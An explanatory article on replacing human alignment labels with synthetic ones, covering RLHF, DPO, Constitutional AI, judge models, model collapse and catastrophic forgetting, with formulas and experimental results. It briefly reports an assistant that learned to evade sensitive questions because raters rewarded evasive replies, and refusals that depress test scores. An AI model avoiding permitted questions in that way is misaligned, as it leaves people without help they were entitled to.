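# Model collapse and catastrophic forgetting when synthetic labels replace human labels in AI alignment

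## How human labels are used in alignment training, and what replaces them

In alignment training, developers take a language model that already predicts text well and train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They use example answers and judgements about which answer is better, and each example or judgement is called an alignment label. People used to supply nearly all of these labels, but language models now supply a growing share. A label produced by a model or a program instead of a person is called a synthetic label.

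Researchers worry that replacing human labels with synthetic ones degrades the trained model, and they mostly discuss two failures. Model collapse is the progressive loss of the original data distribution when developers train models repeatedly on model output. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability because later training overwrote or suppressed it. Whether either occurs depends largely on where in training the synthetic label enters, what produced it and whether the process repeats.

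### From one prompt to a trained model

OpenAI set the pattern for most later work with InstructGPT, a family of models it built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors produced the labels after passing a screening test. One of the paper's sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", can illustrate the whole procedure.

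Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Given a prompt that asks for five ideas, a contractor writes five good ones. The model is trained to imitate this answer by raising the probability, at each position, of the word or word fragment (the token) that the contractor wrote. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

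In the next step, preference labelling, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the career prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which are two answers with a label for the better one, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

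People cannot rank every answer that a model will produce during training, so a second model learns to predict their choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in a form equivalent to

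$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r^*$ is the score assumed to underlie the labellers' choices, and $p^*$ is the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$. The asterisks mark true quantities that nobody observes directly. The probability depends only on $\Delta$, the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of two points gives it about 88%.

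Training then looks for a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\right)\right]$$

in which $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the function that converts a gap in scores into a probability.

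Finally the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Researchers call the whole sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

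The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only the prompts. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

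According to Rafailov and colleagues, this KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from narrowing to a single high-scoring answer. OpenAI also mixed some of the original text-prediction training into this stage to limit performance losses on older tasks, an early remedy for forgetting.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

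$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its reference. Let $\rho_w$ be the policy's probability for the winning answer divided by the reference policy's probability for the same answer, and let $\rho_l$ be the corresponding ratio for the losing answer. The loss, averaged over the labelled pairs, is

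$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\right)\right]$$

For the career prompt, a DPO step takes one pair of answers, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The policy generates no new answers during training, so the method takes little compute but can learn only from answers already in the dataset.

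The equation for the optimal policy also shows how strongly training can magnify a preference in the labels, whether people or models supplied them. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, and labellers choose one of them 73% of the time, a reward gap of about one point. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000, so a modest but consistent preference in the labels can become near-certainty in the policy.

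### Where human judgement enters

In this procedure, people write example answers, compare answers, write the principles others should use to compare them, and evaluate the finished model. The principles are easy to overlook in InstructGPT because they took the form of instructions to contractors, but different instructions would have produced a different model even with the same contractors. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

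A developer can remove human judgement at one of these points and keep it at the others, so descriptions such as "trained on AI feedback" don't specify how much human judgement remains.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known early replacement for human labels came from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels marking answers as harmful. They instead guided it with some worked examples and 16 short principles, the "constitution", which they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

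1. Start with a model that RLHF has already made helpful, using human labels, and give it prompts that invite harmful answers. The set held 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them and a model generated the others.
2. Instruct the model to criticise its own answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle, then to rewrite the answer. In the paper's example a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer recommends an app. The critique objects that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revision advises against it. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt.
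3. Fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions. To preserve helpfulness, add the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts that people had written.
4. Have this fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt. Present them to a feedback model as options A and B, together with one of the principles, and read off the probability that it assigns to each letter. Those two probabilities are the label.
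5. Combine the resulting 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, train one reward model on the mixture, and continue with reinforcement learning exactly as in RLHF.

In some runs, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. It usually committed to one option while reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and policies trained on these labels drifted towards extreme answers. The researchers therefore forced the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60%.

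Synthetic labels made up about 57% of the comparisons. People still supplied every helpfulness comparison, and crowdworkers judged the finished models in more than 18,000 further comparisons. The experiment therefore tests the replacement of harmlessness labels, not the removal of all human labels. Bai and colleagues named the reinforcement learning part RL from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the term now covers any version of RLHF in which AI feedback replaces some or all of the human labels. They also observe that RLHF had already moved partly in this direction, because a reward model scores the answers during reinforcement learning and people never see most of them.

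### Other substitutes

A simpler option is to use a stronger model, either to write the example answers, known as distillation, or to act as a judge and choose between answers that other models wrote. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of synthetic preferences, with starting the wide adoption of DPO. A judge's choices can train a reward model or serve directly as the reward. Using them directly has an advantage, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), because a reward model trained on an early policy's answers may misjudge later ones, whereas a general-purpose judge does not depend on that early sample.

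Judges can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. For the career prompt, it might require exactly five ideas and some practical detail in each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists rubrics and preference comparisons as the main kinds of supervision in fields where no program can check the answer. Models often write the rubrics too. According to *JudgmentBench*, much of this work assumes that a rubric derived from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert.

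A model can also score its own outputs. Zhong and colleagues describe projects that train a model over several rounds on preference pairs and judgements it generates itself. The distinction between self-scoring and scoring by an outside judge is blurred. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that RLAIF has worked even when the model being trained (the generator) and the judge (the evaluator) derive from the same starting model.

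Some methods need no judge. If a question has one correct answer, a developer can sample the model many times, treat the most common answer as correct and reward the samples that match it. The reward can also be the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer. Both methods assume that an answer is more likely to be right if the model produces it often or with high confidence.

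As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic preference data as low in noise and high in bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias remains, and training can magnify it. But human labels can also be systematically biased. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, and the assistant learned to avoid those questions.

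### Three questions to ask of any experiment

"Synthetic data" covers arrangements with little in common, and three questions separate them.

In alignment training, the answer, the label, or both can be synthetic. In ordinary RLHF, a model writes both answers in a pair and a person chooses between them, so the answers are synthetic but the label is human. In SFT, the answer is itself the label, so replacing the human writer with a model makes both synthetic.

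Synthetic labels can come from an outside source or from the model being trained. A stronger judge model, or a program that runs tests on code, can add information that the model being trained lacks. A model that labels its own answers gets no new information from outside, although it may identify good answers more reliably than it writes them.

Synthetic labels can replace human labels once or over repeated rounds of training. OpenAI's procedure allowed for repeated rounds, with contractors comparing answers from the latest policy, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models. Repeated training with fresh human labels each round is a different experiment from repeated training on a model's own output, and replacing the labels once tests neither.

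| Procedure | Writer of the answers | Source of the label | Relation to the model in training | Once or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, example answers | People | The answer itself | Outside | Once |
| InstructGPT, comparisons | Model in training | People | Outside | Mostly once |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness comparisons | Model in training | Feedback model with written principles | Close relative | Once |
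| Distillation | Stronger model | The answer itself | Outside | Usually once per model |
| Self-scoring | Model in training | The same model | Itself | Usually repeated |
| Majority vote or confidence | Model in training | Its own agreement or probabilities | Itself | Repeated when used as a reward |

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Much of the shift from human to synthetic labels is due to price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading model costs less than one cent.

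Models now write most example answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA on two open models, lists a different outside teacher model for almost every subject. Kimi K3 wrote the mathematics and science solutions, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote the competitive programming solutions. Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models supplied newer chat answers.

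Smaller developers do much the same and add human text where models are weak. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs adapted an earlier Nemotron model for use in the United Kingdom. The training mixture included Welsh parliamentary and legal texts produced by professional translators. These texts account for about a third of the examples but less than 2% of the tokens, because most of the other tokens come from long records of models working in a computer terminal. A Qwen model wrote the answers about British customs, using a database of social norms that members of the cultures concerned had validated.

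Human preferences are still used for comparisons, but often indirectly, to train a judge model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number. NVIDIA trained it on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, votes by visitors to the public comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture to train a Qwen model as the judge, which then compares every pair of answers the policy produces for a prompt. A fixed set of preference data can therefore be used to generate an unlimited number of synthetic labels.

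The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy model judges answers itself, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. The report credits this design with good results from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In terms of the three questions above, the answers and labels are both synthetic, and both come from the model being trained, over many rounds. Only the rubrics and the remaining human annotations tie the scores to anything outside the model.

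Some paid human work has moved from ranking answers to building tasks. In 2022, workers at the data company Surge AI compared chatbot answers for Anthropic's Constitutional AI tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) uses five collections of tasks built by the same company's experts, on subjects from software engineering to reading business documents. It describes reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, or a judge grades them by rubric, as now a standard stage of training.

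Evaluation also mixes human and AI judgments. NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also gives ratings from a public arena in which people vote. Lambert says the leading closed laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and describes their practices as more opaque than the published research.

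## Model collapse in repeated training on model output

In some of these arrangements, a model writes answers or labels, developers train a new model on them, and that model supplies the data for the next round. Model collapse develops over repeated rounds of this loop.

The term "model collapse" dates from 2023. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which distinguishes an early stage from a late one. In early model collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare kinds of data are. In late model collapse, it settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and often varies much less.

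They trace the loss to several kinds of error that build up from round to round. The main one is sampling error, which is enough to cause collapse by itself. Any training set is finite, so a rare kind of answer may fail to appear in it, and the next model then has no evidence that such answers exist. Another is limited model capacity. If the data have two separate peaks and the model can represent only one, it gets the shape wrong however much data it receives. On its own, this error causes loss only in the first round, because a model can fully represent its own output. The last is imperfect optimisation, which arises because training procedures have biases and don't reliably find the best fit available to the model.

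### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance $\sigma_0^2$. In each round a program draws $n$ numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and throws the numbers away. It fits by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sampled numbers most probable. The fitted mean is the sample's average. That average lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so the squared deviations around it come out slightly too small. On average the variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$, and after $t$ rounds

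$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) remains after 100 rounds. With 1,000 numbers per round, about 90% would remain. These figures are averages over many runs, and a few runs that happen to keep a large variance raise them. In a typical run with $n = 100$, only about 13% remains after 100 rounds.

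Each round also shifts the mean of the curve by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and later rounds don't correct the shift. These shifts add up to an expected squared displacement of $\sigma_0^2 - \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]$, which is the variance the curve has lost. In the end the model produces the same number over and over, and that number is as far from the true mean, on average, as a single draw from the original data.

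Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance removes the shrinkage on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is one, and over many rounds the variance usually falls. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. The expected distance from the original distribution still grows without limit in this version, because the rare runs that keep a large variance end up very far from the original distribution.

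### Labels from raters who disagree

The same thing happens to labels. Suppose that 20% of raters prefer answers in style B and the rest prefer style A. A developer collects 100 labels, fits a model that reproduces their proportions, uses that model to produce the next 100 labels, and discards the old ones. The first sample might contain 17 votes for B. A model fitted to that sample would choose B 17% of the time, and the 100 labels it produces might contain 14 votes for B, or 21.

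Nothing in the loop pulls B's share back to the original 20%. If a sample ever contains no votes for B, the next model gives B a probability of zero and the style never returns. If all 100 votes are for B, its probability becomes one and stays there. Every run eventually reaches one of these endpoints by chance. Yet the expected share of B in each round equals its share in the round before, so the average over many runs stays at 20%. B must therefore take over completely in 20% of runs and disappear in the other 80%. Shumailov and colleagues prove the general result that each option wins with a probability equal to its original share.

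Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, and their formulas can be used to estimate how long it takes. For two options, the expected number of rounds until one is gone is roughly $2n$ times the entropy of the starting split, a measure of how mixed it is. The entropy of an 80:20 split is 0.50, so this takes about 100 rounds with 100 labels per round and about 10,000 rounds with 10,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply similar reasoning to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text. They argue that, if the simple model is taken at face value, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Rare options disappear much sooner than that, and alignment datasets are far smaller. In addition, $n$ counts only the labels that bear on the disputed point, and a set of 100,000 comparisons might include only 50 in which style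 B is at stake.

The speed also depends on what the labelling model outputs. If it outputs probabilities, as the feedback model did in Constitutional AI, the next model can learn "20% for B" without sampling error in the label. If it always outputs the more likely choice, B disappears in the first round through repeated selection rather than drift.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested for model collapse in OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

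They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own. These continuations formed a dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation. They ran the whole experiment five times in each of two versions:

- With five passes over the data per generation and no original text after the first, later models still learned part of the task but lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points".
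- With ten passes and a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the degradation was minor.

One prompt concerned medieval church towers. The first model's continuation was muddled but stayed on church architecture. By the fifth generation, the model produced a list of languages, and by the ninth, a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repetition might explain the decline, so they penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

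Later generations wrote more text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, as the theory predicts when tails disappear. They also wrote some text that the original model would almost never have produced. Part of the narrowing probably came from the researchers' use of beam search to choose the continuations. Beam search looks for high-probability sequences, so it cut off much of the tail before sampling error could. The experiment shows that a small model can degrade within ten generations of nearly closed training, but it provides little evidence about how fast a modern developer's pipeline would degrade.

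### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the first version of that experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, in which the developer keeps the original data and every synthetic set produced since. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and repeated the cycle of generating data and training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the original data was synthetic. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

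| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced | Round 4, replaced by a larger synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | Not reported |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

Accumulation prevented the rise in loss in every language model tested. The accumulated sets also grew each round, so those models had more data and more training steps. The last column controls for this with a purely synthetic set of the same size, which slowed the rise in loss but did not stop it. A lower temperature makes sampling favour likely words more strongly. Lowering it to 0.3 made replacement far more harmful, and the loss reached 9.85 by round 10.

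Results for other kinds of model were more mixed. Under replacement, a small image generator trained on photographs of faces eventually produced only a single kind of face. Under accumulation, it kept the main variation, such as gender, but its error still rose slowly and details such as glasses became rarer. Minority features can therefore disappear even while the average loss stays low.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Each example has $d$ input features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A round contains $n$ examples. The inputs are the same in every round, and the latest fitted model supplies the new labels, with fresh noise. If each round's labels replace the last, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds is

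$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1} \times k$$

an earlier result that they take from other researchers. If the labels accumulate, they prove that the error is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When added, the labels of round $i$ make up a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so their noise enters the fitted weights at $1/i$ of its full strength and its contribution to the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$. These contributions add because the noise in different rounds is independent. The infinite series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ converges to $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, so the error under accumulation never exceeds the first model's by more than 65%. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. Under replacement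 with ever larger synthetic sets, it is about 5.2 times the first model's and grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider class of statistical models. It also cites an older finding that one round of purely synthetic data doubles an estimate's variance in large samples, which agrees with the replacement formula at $k = 2$.

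The same bound applies to the style example. If the developer keeps the 100 human labels and adds 100 synthetic ones each round, the variance of B's share cannot exceed $0.2 \times 0.8/100 \times \pi^2/6$, however many rounds follow. That is a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with four for the human sample alone. Fresh human labels also limit the drift. If the developer discards old data but takes 10 of every 100 labels from the raters, B's share fluctuates around 20% with a standard deviation of about nine points. A share that falls to zero can recover, because the raters' next labels can include B.

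Training on all the accumulated data eventually becomes expensive, so a developer may train on only part of it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collapse or Thrive*. When every round used a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, they saw "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation". Schaeffer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, report that the loss appears to stabilise, but add that nobody had proved a theorem for this case. The share of human labels still shrinks as the pool grows. In the style example, a random sample of 100 labels from the pool after 50 rounds would include an average of two from people.

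### Small amounts of synthetic data

Accumulation looks much less safe in the work of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also use linear regression, but they study one mixture of real and synthetic data, with no loop. The inputs have the same distribution in both parts, and the synthetic labels follow a wrong rule. In the simplest case, with many more examples than features, the error is approximately

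$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $n$ is now the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic fraction and $c^2$ is the average squared gap between the synthetic rule's labels and the true rule's. More data shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but leaves the right-hand term untouched, so the error levels off at $p^2c^2$.

That floor can be very low. With $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, 100 features and 1% synthetic labels, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error takes a million examples to fall to that level. With 10% synthetic labels, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error reaches it at 10,000 examples. "Collapse" in this sense means that extra data has stopped helping, and the model can still be very accurate. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but doesn't remove it.

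The damage comes entirely from the fixed gap between the rules. In the regression loop of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the labels contain only random errors, which partly cancel as data accumulate. A judge that consistently favors long answers would produce the kind of error that Dohmatob and colleagues study. Human raters with the same preference would too, since the formula is the same whether a wrong rule comes from a person or a program.

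Their experiments partly support the theory. Small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving when another network supplied some of the labels, and the effect was worse for larger networks. The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of stories from the original dataset and stories written by another GPT-2. Moderate synthetic fractions slowed improvement, but the researchers did not observe a plateau, which they expected at larger scale. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gives reason not to extrapolate from such small models. In large-scale pretraining for a single round, mixing natural text with rephrased text sped up learning considerably. Textbook-style text written from scratch by a model often made results worse, so the content of the synthetic data mattered more than whether a model had written it.

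### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Much of the apparent disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight. Three define collapse by the error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks, whole clusters vanish or blur together, rare data disappear, or the model starts producing things absent from the original distribution. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, the relation between the amount of data and the error.

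The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment with a generator of face images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. The definition also determines whether the regression results count as collapse. Under accumulation, the error stays bounded, so it is not collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition. But the error also doesn't fall as synthetic data are added, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse.

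The definition of collapse can also shift within a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Shumailov and colleagues define collapse by lost tails and a distorted distribution, then prove that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In the bell-curve example, the wandering mean causes that growth, not the lost tails. Schaeffer and colleagues read an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity in the language-model experiment rose, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50% above the first model's, which is hard to describe as unlimited decline.

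They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error for large models trained on web data, because real data remain available and accumulate. They do expect some rare data to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much. Their forecast rests partly on their own studies, whose mathematics is easy to check. The forecast also assumes the conditions of pretraining, which may not hold in alignment training. As of December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still reported that the field had no general definition.

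In alignment, "model collapse" is clearest as a term for the progressive loss of the original distribution over repeated rounds of training, including disappearing tails, shrinking variance and a drifting centre. This definition excludes a one-time fall in quality after a change of labels. It also excludes the error floor from a consistently wrong judge, which is a problem of biased labels.

It also distinguishes model collapse from mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few kinds of output. Mode collapse can occur after a single round of training on human preferences, as in the earlier calculation where a 73% preference became a ratio of about 22,000 to one. A closed loop can end in mode collapse, as it did with the single kind of face, but it can also go wrong while the output is still varied, for example when the share of style B drifts from 20% to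 50%.

### When people write the prompts and models supply the labels

Much of the theory applies to alignment training with human prompts, because both regression analyses keep the distribution of inputs fixed and change only the labels. The bound of $\pi^2/6$ and the floor of $p^2c^2$ therefore describe the effect of synthetic labels alone, although a language model is much more complicated than a weighted sum. The OPT-125m experiment also started every continuation from a real Wikipedia passage.

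A fixed set of human prompts keeps rare questions in the training set, whereas they can disappear when models also write the prompts. A question about Welsh land law, for example, stays in every round, and only the answers to it can become less varied. How this happens depends on the kind of label. If the label is an example answer, the next model imitates a finite sample of its predecessor's answers to each prompt, and unusual answers can drop out as rare numbers do in the bell curve. Neural networks share what they learn across similar prompts, which should slow the loss but can also spread errors from one prompt to others.

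Preference labels behave differently because a judge can only choose between the answers it receives. Once the policy stops writing answers in style B, neither a model judge nor a human rater can choose one, even if they would have preferred it. Restoring the style requires an answer from another source, such as a person or an older model. Reinforcement learning also departs from the theory in a more basic way, because it pushes the policy towards high scores instead of copying the proportions in the data. The drift formulas describe the sampling error in such a loop but not this pressure.

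A judge that stays fixed while the policy changes doesn't accumulate sampling error from round to round. It makes the same mistakes each time, so the formula with a constant gap $c^2$ describes it better than the one that grows with $k$. Error compounds as in the second formula only if developers refit the judge to its own labels or to those of a model it has trained.

The argument that collapse is unlikely because data accumulate is weaker for alignment than for pretraining. Web data remain available after a model is trained, but alignment developers might realistically replace old comparisons because these concern answers that the current policy no longer produces. Schaeffer and colleagues discount one stability theorem because it assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, which they say no frontier developer does in pretraining. Repeated alignment rounds often do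 start that way, so the theorem may be more relevant to them. It also requires a good first model and a large enough share of real data in every round.

### Several models learning from one another

Most of this theory concerns one model training on its own output, but developers now train on the output of many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. A source with no incoming arrows never changes, and they call it stable. It can be a supply of real data or a frozen model trained on real data.

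They say that a model collapses if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit over many rounds. They prove which models collapse for linear regression and, when samples are large, for a broader class of statistical models. A learning model in the network collapses if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models, or if it is downstream of such a model. All the others avoid collapse.

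In the simplest case of model collapse, a model trains only on its own latest output. Adding real data prevents the collapse, provided that they make up at least a fixed share of each round's training set. A model can also train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its teacher draws only on stable sources, which is consistent with the usual success of distillation.

However, real data don't always protect a model. In one of their examples, three models learn only from one another, while a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if most of its data are real, because it inherits a fixed fraction of the closed group's errors, which grow without limit. Preference shares can't drift that far, since they stay between 0 and 100%. If the closed group has lost style B, a model that takes half its labels from the group and half from raters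 will learn a share of about 10% for B instead of 20%.

In these terms, a frozen outside judge and a released model whose weights no longer change are both stable sources. NVIDIA's use of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models as teachers does not create a closed loop by itself. A loop would form if later versions of those models learned from Nemotron's output. Under the theorem, that loop would be harmless as long as stable data reached every model in it and no closed group fed into it. The theorem assumes that all the models are trained to learn the same distribution and that frozen sources were fitted to real examples of it. It therefore describes how random errors spread between developers, but not the effect of a consistent bias in a shared teacher.

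## Catastrophic forgetting during alignment training

A model can lose abilities when later training conflicts with earlier training. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a single round of training, even with human-written labels. If a developer fine-tunes a chat model only on arithmetic puzzles, the updates change parameters that the model also uses for conversation, and the data contains no conversations to correct those changes. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in small neural networks in 1989.

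Catastrophic forgetting damages abilities that the new training data don't cover, so it can happen even when the data are excellent, whereas model collapse happens because the data get poorer from round to round. If a model is being trained on arithmetic puzzles, for example, fresh human labels for the puzzles would slow a collapse but wouldn't protect the model's ability to hold a conversation. Repeatedly training a model on synthetic labels can cause both problems, since each round can degrade the data and also adds more training that can erode earlier abilities.

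### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during alignment training an "alignment tax". OpenAI observed one in InstructGPT, which learned from human labels, so this loss can occur without synthetic labels. An 8-billion-parameter model that became less helpful after Constitutional AI training, covered in a later section, may be another example.

The alignment tax can include more than forgetting. A model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives may score lower on a chemistry test without having forgotten any chemistry. The size of the tax also varies. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that found losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, ranging from about 2% after SFT and DPO to about 10% after fine-tuning on a series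 of tasks.

### Counting the questions a model no longer answers

Most studies compare a model's average score before and after training. The average hides losses on some questions when the model gains on others. For example, a model could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after alignment training, even though it now gets 12 of the original 80 wrong and 12 of the other 20 right.

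Harmon and colleagues therefore track each question. Their measure of forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They count changes from wrong to right separately and call them backward transfer.

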